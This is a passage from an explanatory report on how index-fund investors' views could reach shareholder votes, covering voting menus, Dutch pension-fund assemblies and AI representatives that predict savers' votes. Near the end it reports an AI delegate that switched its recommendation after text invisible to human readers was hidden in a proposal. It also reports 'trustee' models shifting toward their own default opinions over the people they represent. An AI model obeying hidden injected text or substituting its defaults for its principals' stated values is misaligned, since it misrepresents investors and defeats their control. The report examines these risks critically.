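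Companies have an obvious interest in those votes. At Goldman Sachs in 2025, about a third of the votes cast were against $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, Hunter reports, and holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. If those holders had all voted with the board, opposition would have fallen to about a quarter without any opponent changing sides. The real effect would be smaller, since not everyone would enrol and some of the unvoted shares belong to institutions.

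McRitchie objects that shareholders can automate their votes only if they want to support the board. Someone who supports the board signs up once, but someone who usually opposes large pay packages has to vote by hand at every company, every year. Vanguard's figures support his objection. When investors had five policies to choose from, even in the year when the board-aligned policy was most popular, 62% of participating assets went to the other four. Many of those investors chose Vanguard's own policy, which usually agrees with boards, but more than a third of the assets went to Egan-Jones or Glass Lewis.

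The SEC's staff has nevertheless accepted the one-option design, most recently at Goldman Sachs and Tesla. This clearance means the staff doesn't plan to recommend enforcement action. It doesn't require a company to offer shareholders any instruction other than voting with the board.

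## Asking investors directly: surveys, interviews and assemblies

When a saver picks the Glass Lewis ESG policy from Vanguard's menu, the choice doesn't show whether they care more about climate change or about women on boards, or how much money they would give up for either. The policy also covers subjects, such as the choice of auditor, that the saver has probably never thought about. To vote well on someone's behalf, an asset manager or an AI system needs to know which outcomes the person values, how much return they would give up for them, and which subjects they would rather leave to someone else.

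In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) doubt that financial return settles most votes, so managers may need to ask investors what they value. They cite a count of a hundred environmental and social resolutions at very large American companies between 2021 and 2023, in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all voted the same way on only 31%. BlackRock supported 73% of the resolutions on civil rights and racial equity, while Vanguard opposed every one. Different financial forecasts could explain some of this, but such a consistent split on one subject looks more like a difference in values.

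### How naming a cost changes the answer

People are more likely to support a good cause when it appears to be free. Bauer, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Investor Democracy*, asked 43 members of a Dutch pension fund which statement best described their wishes. Of these, 56% wanted the fund to invest sustainably even if this might lower their pensions. Another 26% wanted it only if it would raise their pensions, 5% opposed it and 14% had no opinion. A question that didn't mention pensions could therefore have found as many as 81% in favour, even though nearly a third of those supporters would not have accepted a lower pension.

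Support also depends on the size of the commitment. After three days of discussion, 85% of the same group wanted the fund to do more impact investing, which here means lending to unlisted firms for projects with explicit social or environmental aims. But only 52% voted to recommend raising it from 1% of the fund's assets to 10%. Naming that figure reduced support by about a third of the group, even though the money would be invested, not lost.

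Members also found it easier to say what they valued than what the fund should do. In the first survey, 86% could choose a statement about their aims, but 67% had no opinion on whether the fund should do more or less sustainable investing. A manager would probably learn more by asking savers about aims and costs than by asking them to judge policies.

### Vanguard's surveys

The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 914 investors for Vanguard in mid-2026. Almazora reports that 85% thought it important that managers consider investors' wishes when voting, and 55% were strongly interested in programmes that let them take part. Vanguard had an interest in finding demand for its programme, and respondents could say their wishes were important without having to act on them. That summer, only about 2% of eligible Vanguard investors had chosen a voting policy.

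In an earlier Ipsos survey for Vanguard, conducted in February and March 2025, the subjects investors most wanted a say on were executive pay (44%), dividends (41%) and board membership (30%) (Lynn, 2025). None of these is an environmental or social issue, although disputes over such issues are the usual reason for consulting savers. American boards normally set dividends without a shareholder vote, so dividends rarely appear on a ballot.

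Only 47% of respondents knew that fund managers vote at shareholder meetings, yet a third said they would be willing to change firms to gain influence over those votes. Some of that third probably learned about the issue from the questionnaire itself, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would do.

### Dutch savers vote on their own pensions

People can exaggerate their generosity in a survey because nobody will hold them to it. In *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, Bauer, Ruof and Smeets avoided this problem by working with Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a pension fund for Dutch retail workers that promised to carry out its members' decision. The fund had €20.8 billion in 2018. Its members can't move their pensions elsewhere, and poor returns can reduce their benefits or raise their contributions. In eight of the previous ten years, their pensions had not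 risen with inflation.

In 2018, members voted on whether the fund should put more pressure on companies that performed badly on selected Sustainable Development Goals, a set of social and environmental aims adopted by the United Nations. Of the 1,669 who took part, 67.9% supported the policy, 10.8% opposed it and 21.2% had no opinion. Even among those who expected it to lower returns, 58% supported it.

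Bauer, Ruof and Smeets checked whether members had misunderstood the question or answered carelessly. Changing the default answer made no difference, and neither confusion nor a lack of information explained the result. Members who scored higher on a separate measure of concern for others were more likely to vote yes, as were supporters of political parties with greener programmes. The ballot offered only two choices besides "no opinion", because a third can encourage tactical voting. For instance, someone who wants a fund to stop an activity might vote to keep it at its present level for fear that it will expand.

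Low turnout is harder to deal with. Only 6.7% of the members invited took part, so fewer than one in twenty of those invited voted yes. The participants' party preferences were close to the last national election result, which rules out an obvious political bias. But people who answer a pension fund's email about sustainability may care more about it than those who don't, whichever party they support. A yes vote also shows only that someone would accept some risk to their pension, not how large a loss would change their mind.

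The vote changed how the fund behaved as a shareholder. Within a year, the number of companies it held talks with rose from 394 to 568, and it voted more often at shareholder meetings. In 2020, after Bauer, Ruof and Smeets explained these changes to members, 56.5% of 3,186 respondents supported the expanded talks, a noticeably smaller share than had voted for the policy. But among the 246 people who answered both surveys, nearly 99% of the original supporters still favoured the fund's approach. The lower figure may therefore reflect a different question and different respondents more than any change of mind.

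### Paying for results or for a principle

Proposals differ in how much good they would do, but many savers apparently wouldn't pay more for a larger benefit. Bauer, Cooper and colleagues cite studies by Heeb and others and by Bonnefon and others in which people who invest sustainably showed little sensitivity to the actual effect of their investments. This weakens the welfare argument for shareholder voting, which assumes that investors care more when they can prevent more harm.

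A simplified part of Bauer, Cooper and colleagues' model describes the difference. Let *s* be the share of a portfolio in sustainable investments and Δ*I* the extra good these do compared with ordinary ones. The moral satisfaction that a saver gets from them is:

*s*[(1 − η) + ηΔ*I*]

The saver's concern with results, η, lies between 0 and 1. If η is 0, only the share matters, and investments that do ten times as much good are no more satisfying. If η is 1, they are ten times as satisfying. Another number in the model sets how much this satisfaction matters to the saver relative to money.

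Two savers might be willing to give up the same return but want different votes. Suppose a company has said it will ignore an advisory resolution on weapons sales. A saver who objects to weapons on principle may still want the fund to vote for the resolution, while one who cares about results may prefer the fund to use its influence where a company might listen.

Bauer, Cooper and colleagues suspected that some savers rely on principles because they don't know enough to judge results. If so, their answers should change once they learn more about the subject, and an investor assembly is meant to teach them.

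### An assembly of 150 investors

Hart and colleagues propose that a few savers study the issues on behalf of the others. Each year, a large index fund would choose 150 investors for an assembly by lottery, weighted by how much each had invested. Someone with $500,000 in the fund would be about ten times as likely to be picked as someone with $50,000, but each member would have one vote. If someone declined, the organisers would draw a similar person instead. Investors could opt out of the assembly's decisions and choose their own voting policy. At first, they could do this even after seeing the results.

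The assembly would meet over two weekends in the autumn, before the main season for shareholder meetings. During the first weekend, members would talk in groups of ten and choose at least two subjects. A committee of members would then pick experts and briefing materials, and everyone would study the materials for a month. At the second weekend, the assembly would write voting guidelines for the fund. A guideline could be precise, such as supporting cuts in carbon emissions that cost up to $100 a ton, or broad, such as preventing undue animal suffering. The manager would apply the guidelines to actual proposals and could initially overrule them, but only with a detailed explanation.

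A group this small can still include most minorities. If investors with a particular view hold a fraction *x* of the money, the chance that at least one of *n* members shares it is about 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. With 150 members and a view held by 2%, that is 95%. The assembly is less reliable on close questions, where a position with 49% support among investors would win a simple majority more than a third of the time by chance. Hart and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold of 60%, which reduces that risk to below 1%. But a position with 55% support would then pass only about one time in eight.

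Hart and colleagues estimate the cost of an assembly at $1.1 million, including travel, hotels and $200 a day for each member. For comparison, they put the cost of BlackRock's stewardship team at $10.5 million or more. Vanguard has $1.2 trillion in funds that track the S&P 500, so a saver with $50,000 in one of them would pay about five cents a year for the assembly. The paper gives the cost as one seven-thousandth of a basis point (a basis point is 0.01%), but its own figures work out to about 64 times as much. A fund with only $1 billion would have to spend 0.11% of its assets on the same assembly, nearly three times the total fee rate on Vanguard's S&P 500 funds. The proposal therefore suits the largest funds, or smaller ones that can share an assembly.

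American workplace pensions also face a legal obstacle. Hart and colleagues cite an argument that the Supreme Court's *Dudenhoeffer* decision, which defined pension "benefits" as financial, dealt only with the duty of prudence and did not settle the duty of loyalty. A plan that relied on this argument would take a considerable risk after *Spence v. American Airlines*, in which the judge found a breach of the duty of loyalty and barred votes for non-financial ends.

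### The Dutch pilot

Pensioenfonds Detailhandel held a smaller assembly in February and March 2024, bringing 49 members to Utrecht for three days of expert talks and discussion about sustainable investing. By the end, the share who wanted more sustainable investing had risen from 24% to 63%, while the share with no opinion had fallen from 67% to 16%. Most of the change came from members who had started without an opinion, and those who already had one hardly changed their views.

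The share of members willing to accept a lower pension barely changed, from 56% before to 53% after, but their reasons for wanting sustainable investment changed much more. The share who wanted it on principle, whatever its effects, fell from 35% to 9%, while the share who wanted it for its results rose from 21% to 44%. Members who reported learning more were more likely to change in this way. Bauer, Cooper and colleagues conclude that an apparently firm principle can sometimes be a shortcut for people who lack information.

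That is plausible, but the evidence comes from 43 completed surveys with no comparison group. The experts had also spent much of the three days discussing which methods work, so members may have learned which answer sounded better informed. A year later, most of the 30 members who answered a follow-up survey gave the same reason as they had at the end of the assembly, which suggests they weren't just trying to please the organisers.

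The assembly made 49 recommendations. The board accepted several directly, including investment in Dutch social housing and a preference for companies with better records on labour rights. Because impact investing could lower pensions, the board put that question to all the members, and it limited the proposed increase to 5% of assets. In May and June 2025, 13,691 members voted:

| Impact investing | Share of votes |
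|---|---|
| Expand from 1% of assets to between 2% and 5% | 41.5% |
| Keep at 1% | 31.3% |
| Stop | 13.2% |
| No opinion | 14.0% |

The board kept its promise to adopt the most popular option, which will move between €300 million and €1.2 billion into impact investments. The fund had emailed about 220,000 members, and 6.1% responded. Over half the voters were retired, compared with 13% of the membership, so Bauer, Cooper and colleagues adjusted the results for age, sex, income and whether members were still paying in. The ballot warned that returns might be lower and risks higher. It also explained that 5% of the fund's assets corresponded to €15 of each person's monthly contributions. That figure is the amount invested, so voters still had no estimate of how much they might lose.

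*Bringing Democracy to Finance* (Smeets, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a preplanned experiment within the vote. Before voting, 30% of members read about the assembly and saw that 85% of its participants wanted to expand impact investing. Another 30% saw the same figures attributed to a 15-minute questionnaire. The remaining 40% saw neither, and 36.9% of them voted to expand. Support was 8.6 percentage points higher among those who read about the assembly and 7.6 points higher among those who read about the questionnaire, and the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. Voters were influenced by what other members thought, but knowing that those members had studied the issue for three days had little or no additional effect.

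This influence may have affected the result, because most voters saw the figures. If all the extra support for expansion came from people who would otherwise have voted to keep impact investing at 1%, expansion would have led that option by only about one point without the experiment, instead of ten. The information was also selective, because voters saw the 85% support for an unspecified increase but not the 52% support for a target of 10%.

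### Who turns up and who briefs them

Hart and colleagues regard self-selection as the weakest point of any assembly. In the Dutch case, 20,000 invitations produced 154 volunteers, fewer than 1%, even though the fund offered €360, travel costs and childcare. The organisers chose a group that matched the fund's members on age, sex, ethnicity and income, and matched the Dutch public on whether they put the environment or economic growth first. This removes the most obvious imbalances, but people who will give up three days to discuss pensions may be unusual in other ways, such as trusting experts or enjoying argument.

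The Dutch fund chose responsible investing as the subject in advance, which may have appealed most to members who already cared about it. To attract fewer enthusiasts for one cause, Hart and colleagues would let members set the agenda after the draw. A fund could also survey all its investors beforehand and select a group with a similar spread of opinions.

Special interests could also capture the assembly, because its members would influence a great many votes but never face re-election. Hart and colleagues propose keeping members' names private while the assembly is at work, holding secret ballots and restricting some members from later working for companies with a stake in the votes. They argue that ordinary savers, who serve once and have no career in the field, are harder to corrupt than politicians or proxy advisors.

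It may be easier to influence the briefing than to bribe the members. The Dutch assembly's speakers included people from the Netherlands Advisory Board on Impact Investing and the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment. Over the three days, the share of members who believed sustainable investing does more good than ordinary investing rose from 56% to 91%. But members chose the topics themselves, independent academics helped select the speakers, and members did not become more optimistic about returns. The briefing seems to have been open about the financial cost, but it's harder to tell whether it was as balanced about the benefits.

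Even so, an assembly has a clear advantage over a survey when two thirds of people start with no opinion. A fund could limit the damage from an unrepresentative group by putting costly recommendations to a wider vote, as the Dutch board did. Others are trying assemblies too. In 2025, a panel of 56 Norwegians made 19 recommendations on how their country should use its oil fund, and investESG's *Pension Funds* (2026) reports that some of Europe's biggest pension funds are holding assemblies. Hart and colleagues mention no index fund that has held one.

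### Interviews run by a language model

A language model could hold a long conversation with each of thousands of people, whereas assemblies hear from only a few and surveys ask fixed questions. Li and co-authors introduced the general method in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. The model asks a person questions in ordinary language, chooses each new question based on the earlier answers, and uses the whole conversation to infer what the person would want in new cases.

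The model might begin by asking the saver with $50,000 in an index fund what the fund should consider besides returns. If the saver mentioned pollution, the model could ask whether they would still support a cleaner policy if it cost them $5 a year, or $50, and whether it would matter that the company could ignore the vote. It could then ask which of the usual ballot items the saver would rather leave to the manager. Finally, it would summarize the saver's answers and apply the summary to a few past proposals, so the saver could correct any votes that looked wrong.

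An interview would capture combinations that no menu offers, such as opposing large pay packages but siding with the board on everything else. The record could also be used to build an AI representative, which *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes as an alternative to investor assemblies. But most savers would probably never start an interview. It takes more effort than a questionnaire, and fewer than 7% of the Dutch members answered questionnaires about their own pensions.

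The model's wording could also shape the answers. Dutch voters moved by about eight points after seeing what 43 other people thought. If a model mentioned that many investors worry about climate change, it might have a similar effect, especially on savers who had no opinion before. Leading questions would also be harder to catch than in a printed questionnaire, because a model may word its questions differently for every saver.

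Managers keep control of any subject that savers leave to them, so they have a reason to prefer wordings that encourage delegation. "Would you like our specialists to handle this?" and "Should we decide this without you?" ask for the same permission, but the first will probably get more people to agree. A manager could settle the wording of the questions about cost and delegation in advance and have someone independent approve it. It could also give randomly chosen groups of savers different versions of the interview, as the Dutch researchers did with their ballot information, and measure how far the answers differ. To check an individual saver's answers, the manager could have the model repeat a question about the same trade-off some time later, in different words. If the answers conflict, the model should record the saver as undecided.

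## AI representatives that predict how each investor would vote

A fund could not ask even its most willing investors about every ballot item at five hundred companies, but a model could predict their other votes from what they have already told the fund. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes giving each fund investor an AI representative, a model that receives information about the investor's preferences and predicts or casts their vote. The paper reports no test on investors. Other researchers have tested how well models predict people's answers to surveys and policy questions, with mixed results.

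### How the proposed system would work

Suppose the saver with $50,000 in an index fund supports most climate proposals but works for an airline and makes an exception for airlines. None of Vanguard's five policies fits those views. Under the AI representative proposal, the fund would ask about the saver's general background and specific opinions, using multiple-choice questions and open ones that bring out the saver's reasons. It would ask again from time to time, including about climate before the spring if it expected many climate proposals then.

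Everything the fund has learned about investor *i* becomes an input, *x*ᵢ. The other input is the text of the proposal, *p*ₖ. What the paper calls a policy function turns the two into a probability that the investor supports the proposal:

π(*x*ᵢ, *p*ₖ) = P(*y*ᵢₖ = 1 | *x*ᵢ, *p*ₖ)

Here *y*ᵢₖ is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against. For the airline worker, the model might return 0.9 for an emissions report at a cement company and 0.3 for the same report at an airline. The fund would weight each prediction by the investor's stake and add up the results.

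Rounding each investor's probability of voting yes to a yes or a no before counting can badly distort the total. If a thousand investors with equal stakes each have a 0.6 probability of voting yes, rounding gives a thousand votes in favour. Adding the probabilities instead gives 600, which is much closer to the true total if the probabilities are right.

The fund could build the function by prompting a model or by fine-tuning one. With prompting, every investor shares one model, and only the information in the prompt differs. The fund can read the probability from the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", or ask the model to state it. With fine-tuning, the fund trains the model further on investors' own decisions. This may be more accurate, but a model fine-tuned only on ESG decisions might predict merger votes poorly. Prompting also makes mistakes easier to fix. If the record lists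 an investor's old job, for example, the investor only has to change that line.

After each vote, the saver would get a notification with the AI's decision and reasons. They could correct a misunderstanding or add context for next time. This feedback would work well for a few important votes. If a saver in an S&P 500 fund were notified of every vote, they would receive thousands of notifications a year, and most mistakes would go unnoticed.

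The paper sets out five criteria for judging any system of shareholder representation:

- how far each investor's own values and priorities reach the final vote
- how accurately the system captures and carries out those preferences
- whether the preferences are ones that investors would hold after learning about the proposal and thinking it through
- what the system costs in money and time
- how much it encourages investors to understand and take part in corporate decisions

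AI representatives look strongest on the first criterion and on cost, because they don't bundle issues together as a menu does and, unlike an assembly, can include everyone. Researchers have to measure their accuracy. Accuracy can also conflict with the third criterion, because a model that perfectly copies an uninformed opinion produces an accurate but uninformed vote.

### How accurately models predict people's answers

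*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence, and its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The model then predicted each person's answers to questions it had not seen them answer.

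| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Both, using a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People changed about a fifth of their own answers within two weeks, so no representative could match them perfectly. Researchers sometimes adjust for this by dividing a model's score by the share of answers people kept, which produced the widely quoted figure of 85% in an earlier version of the study. On that measure, the best result with Claude is 92%, but guessing the most common answer gets 75%. Improvement over guessing is more informative. The interview and survey answers together close about two thirds of the gap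 between guessing and people's own consistency.

Demographic details added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions. This is a serious problem for the shareholder proposal, because a fund knows little more than demographic details about savers who have never answered its questions. Most savers would probably never give an interview, so the fund would be guessing their votes from their age and address.

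A shorter interview might be enough. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They paid participants $60 for the full interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. For a saver with $50,000 invested, $60 is 0.12% of the investment, or about three years' fees on a Vanguard S&P 500 fund.

The model did worse on choices involving real money. Participants played five economic games in which they could keep money or share it. Interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions, which were no more accurate than assuming that everyone made the average choice. The predictions also leaned too far towards maximizing earnings. A saver deciding whether to accept a lower return to prevent pollution faces a similar choice, so a model could describe the saver's opinions well and still misjudge how much money they would give up.

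Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built models of individual people, known as digital twins, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hidden fees to hiring algorithms, and compared each person's answers with their twin's. They measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale, so predicting 6 when the person chose 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

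The twins were somewhat better at ranking people, for instance by how strongly they felt about something. The correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone. Correlations were lower on political questions. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to answer correctly even when the person didn't.

The two studies' results differ partly because the researchers asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about things the twins' original questions had not covered. Their main model was GPT-4.1, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini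 3 Pro, did no better overall. Many ballot items would also be new to savers, so Peng and colleagues' weaker results are a more realistic guide to votes on unfamiliar subjects. A good interview could include direct questions about familiar subjects such as executive pay.

Accuracy also differs between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. When Park and colleagues used both interviews and surveys, the largest accuracy gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, about as large as the gap in those groups' own consistency. The gaps by education and income also shrank. More information therefore seems to make prediction fairer as well as more accurate, but only for people who provide it.

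### Predicting policy choices

A shareholder proposal resembles a government policy more than a typical survey question. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The researchers fine-tuned models on data from half the participants, then gave the models the other half's demographic details and asked which policy each person would choose. The best model was right 77% of the time and several others about 70%, against 50% for random guessing. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without one.

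The models usually did better than a simple rule that assumed left-wing participants always preferred Lula's policies and conservatives always preferred Bolsonaro's, which suggests that predicting each person's views can capture preferences that a ready-made package misses. The predictions were even more useful for estimating the group's overall preferences. Responses from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%.

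*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 predicted people's support for policies from interview transcripts with 82% average accuracy. How good this accuracy is depends on how divided people were. If 80% of them supported a policy, a model could score 80% by predicting that everyone supported it.

### The closest evidence on shareholder votes

No published test appears to compare a language model's predictions with the votes of a large group of investors. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes a trial with one person and one proposal. A political scientist gave Claude Opus 4.5 an account of their views on corporate governance and asked about a proposal for Microsoft to report on human-rights risks from its AI. The model recommended voting against it, for the reasons its user would have given. The user then added a message to the proposal, invisible to human readers, claiming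 that the big asset managers supported it, and the model recommended voting for it. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* calls such representatives "incorruptible", which this trial contradicts.

Individual shareholders' votes are quite predictable even without a language model. Jackson and Zytnick (2025), in *Individual Investor Ideology*, studied votes that people cast on shares they owned directly between 2015 and 2017. A single dimension, running from trust in management to distrust of it, explained 56% of the variation. According to their ECGI summary of the same name, the data covered more than 500 million votes. Someone who had voted for an environmental or social proposal was three times as likely to vote against management at a different company the next year. Investors in more Republican areas voted with management more often.

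If fund savers think like the shareholders Jackson and Zytnick studied, a few questions about their attitude to management might predict most of their votes. That would make AI representatives easier to build but also less necessary, because a short menu of voting packages could serve savers nearly as well. Jackson and Zytnick suggest that choosing a package may convey as much as voting on each proposal. The shareholders they studied may not be typical, though, since most individual shareholders don't vote, and savers in index funds never chose the companies they own.

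These votes also show why a fund should be suspicious of a single accuracy figure. Individual voters supported management's proposals 90% of the time on average, so a model that always predicted a vote in favor would be right about 90% of the time. Support for environmental and social proposals averaged about 30%, so always predicting a vote against them would be right about 70% of the time. A representative that scored 73% on those proposals, roughly Park and colleagues' best result with Claude, would be only about 3 percentage points more accurate.

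### How an accurate model can pick the wrong side

Suppose a fund has 1,000 investors with equal stakes, and 550 of them support a proposal. A model correctly predicts the votes of 80% of the supporters and 90% of the opponents. It counts 440 supporters and 45 opponents as votes in favour, for a total of 485, or 48.5%. The model therefore predicts a majority against the proposal, even though it was right about 84.5% of the investors, a higher rate than Park and colleagues or Gudiño-Rosero found.

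If the fund knows both error rates, it can recover the true total. With true support *s*, the model reports:

0.80*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*) = 0.10 + 0.70*s*

Setting this equal to 0.485 gives:

*s* = (0.485 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.55

The fund needs to know the model's accuracy separately for supporters and opponents. If it knew only that the model was right about 85% of the time and applied that rate to both groups, it would calculate (0.485 − 0.15) / 0.70, or about 48%, and still side with the minority.

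To learn the two error rates, the fund would have to compare predictions with real answers from a random sample of investors. But a random sample of 1,000 could estimate support to within about three percentage points without any model. The predictions save effort only if error rates measured on some proposals also hold for others. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy varied a great deal between subjects, so a fund would have to check regularly whether they do.

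The fund also can't use the correction to identify whose votes the model got wrong. The model classed 515 investors as opponents of the proposal. The fund can work out that 110 of them actually support it, but not which 110. If an investor asks whether the model predicted their vote correctly, the fund can only give the odds, which are about 79% for someone classed as an opponent.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative as one that leaves the participants as well off, on average, as if they had taken part themselves. In the experiment, small groups of people in Britain wrote opinions on political questions. An AI mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers then replaced some of the criticisms with ones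 written by models fine-tuned on data from earlier participants. The resulting statements scored about as well as those based only on the participants' own criticisms.

Another model estimated those scores, so the experiment didn't show that the participants themselves would have been equally satisfied. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so replacing one person was less likely to affect the result. Jarrett and colleagues intended their models to simulate people's decisions, not to take over responsibility for them.

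By their definition, the corrected total of 55% could represent the fund's investors well, even though the model is wrong about 155 of them. That seems reasonable for deciding how a pooled fund should vote. To be honest with its investors, though, the fund should say it used a statistical estimate of what they want, not that a personal representative voted as each of them wished.

### Voting as the saver would now, or with more knowledge

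Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who do what the people they represent currently want, and trustees, who use their own judgment about what would be best for those people. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774, saying that a representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

A delegate model copies people's habits along with their values. Jackson and Zytnick found that individuals were more likely to side with management when the company's shares had recently done well, even when the share price was weak evidence of a proposal's merit. A delegate that predicted their votes perfectly would do the same. Probably few savers would want this if someone pointed it out to them.

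Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both approaches on 100 invented Americans. For the delegate version, a model read a person's biography and predicted their vote on a policy. In one trustee version, it scored how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The total for a yes vote was:

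*U*(yes) = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅

The total for a no vote has the same form, and the trustee picks the vote with the higher total. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

Suppose the model gives a yes vote on an emissions policy 40 points in the first period and 60 in each of the five later ones, and gives a no vote 60 points in the first period and 50 in each later one. If α is 0.5, the no vote wins with a total of about 108 points to 98. If α is 1, the yes vote wins with 340 points to 310. The person and the model's forecasts are the same in both cases, so whoever sets α decides the vote.

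On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, trustee votes that emphasised the long term usually moved towards the experts' position. On contested subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage, they moved towards the model's default, the position it took when it wasn't representing anyone. With GPT-4o, agreement with this default rose from 63% to 83%. Agreement with the models' defaults on contested policies changed most among Republican profiles, rising from 19% to 62%. Among Democratic profiles, it fell from 92% to 86%.

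This is weaker evidence for trustees than it first appears, because the models' default positions matched the experts' on subjects with an expert consensus. A model that gave its default position regardless of the person would therefore produce the same improvement as one that reasoned carefully about the person's interests. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that real people would have to validate the results.

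The main danger for a fund is the shift towards the model's default opinions. The "informed" votes of most of its conservative savers could resemble those opinions. If all the big managers used similar models, the same opinions would influence votes at every company.

Representatives could also try to inform their votes by discussing a proposal with one another. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran almost 6,000 discussions between AI agents about how to divide a budget. Agents had more influence on the result if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude. The outcome therefore depended partly on factors unrelated to the strength of the agents' arguments.

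### Whether anyone can check an informed vote

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea of acting on improved preferences in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what a very powerful AI should aim for. In one example, a person wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. They choose box A because they think the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so there is a clear sense in which they want box B. Yudkowsky uses "extrapolated volition" to mean what a person would want if they knew more and thought better. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* expresses the hope that AI representatives will eventually vote according to investors' extrapolated volition.

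Some shareholder votes resemble the choice of box. A saver might oppose a report on political spending because they think it would be expensive, not knowing that the company already collects all the information. A representative that has this fact can vote for the report without changing the saver's aims. Other cases are harder because learning can also change what people want. To predict how the Dutch assembly's members would vote once informed, a model would have had to predict their shift from principles to results, and different speakers might have shifted them differently.

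The strongest objection to an AI trustee is that nobody can check its votes against opinions that savers never formed. A fund can test an AI delegate by asking savers how they would vote. A saver's disagreement with a trustee proves little, because the trustee is supposed to correct uninformed opinions. A manager could therefore defend any vote by claiming that savers would agree if they understood the matter.

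Under the proposal, savers would see the conclusion they might reach and could accept or reject it. This would give them some control, but their agreement wouldn't reliably show that the prediction was correct, because a persuasive explanation could have changed their minds.

A better test would record the model's predictions first. The fund would then choose savers at random, have someone independent brief them on both sides of the proposal, and let them vote without seeing the predictions. An investor assembly could do much of this. The test could show whether the model predicts how learning about the proposal affects savers' votes, and whether it is wrong more often for some groups. It couldn't confirm the prediction for any saver who hadn't been briefed, and someone would have to decide what counts as a balanced briefing.

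A fund could reasonably let representatives correct savers' plain factual mistakes, as long as it tells savers what it corrected. Overriding savers' values based on a prediction requires much better evidence than anyone has so far. When a saver has clearly answered a question about values, such as whether to accept a lower return for cleaner air, the representative should follow that answer.

### Whether savers would stop paying attention

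People who let software vote for them may lose interest in the decisions and eventually the ability to judge them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* describes this as a serious risk but argues that most retail investors hardly take part now. A representative could give them influence they don't have, and might increase their interest by pointing out a few votes on issues they care about.

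The reply is convincing for savers in index funds, because most of them have never cast a vote or chosen a policy and so have almost no involvement to lose. It's less convincing for people who vote shares they own directly, or who have thought about which policy to choose. If they hand those decisions to a model, they'll give them less thought.

An experiment by Anthis and colleagues with 746 people gives some idea of how people feel about being represented by AI. Each person helped to set a budget for AI safety in three ways: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. People generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in its accuracy explained almost none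 of the preference for taking part directly. Some people complained that they had no agency.

People who sent an agent also learned, or at least reconsidered, slightly less than people who took part directly. They changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points afterward, compared with 15.4 for those who took part directly. The difference is small, but the people with agents had just been interviewed on the subject, which may have prompted them to reconsider. A saver who answers some questions once and never returns would have much less reason to do so.

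For most savers, the realistic alternative to an AI representative is the manager's own voting policy, so even a rough estimate of savers' views could be an improvement. The greater risk may be that people mistake predicted votes for real ones. A manager could announce that 55% of its investors supported a proposal when hardly any of them had heard of it, and a company's board might give that figure more weight than the manager's opinion. To prevent this, the manager could report how many investors answered questions themselves and how many votes it predicted from demographic details alone.

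## Combining millions of preferences into one fund's vote

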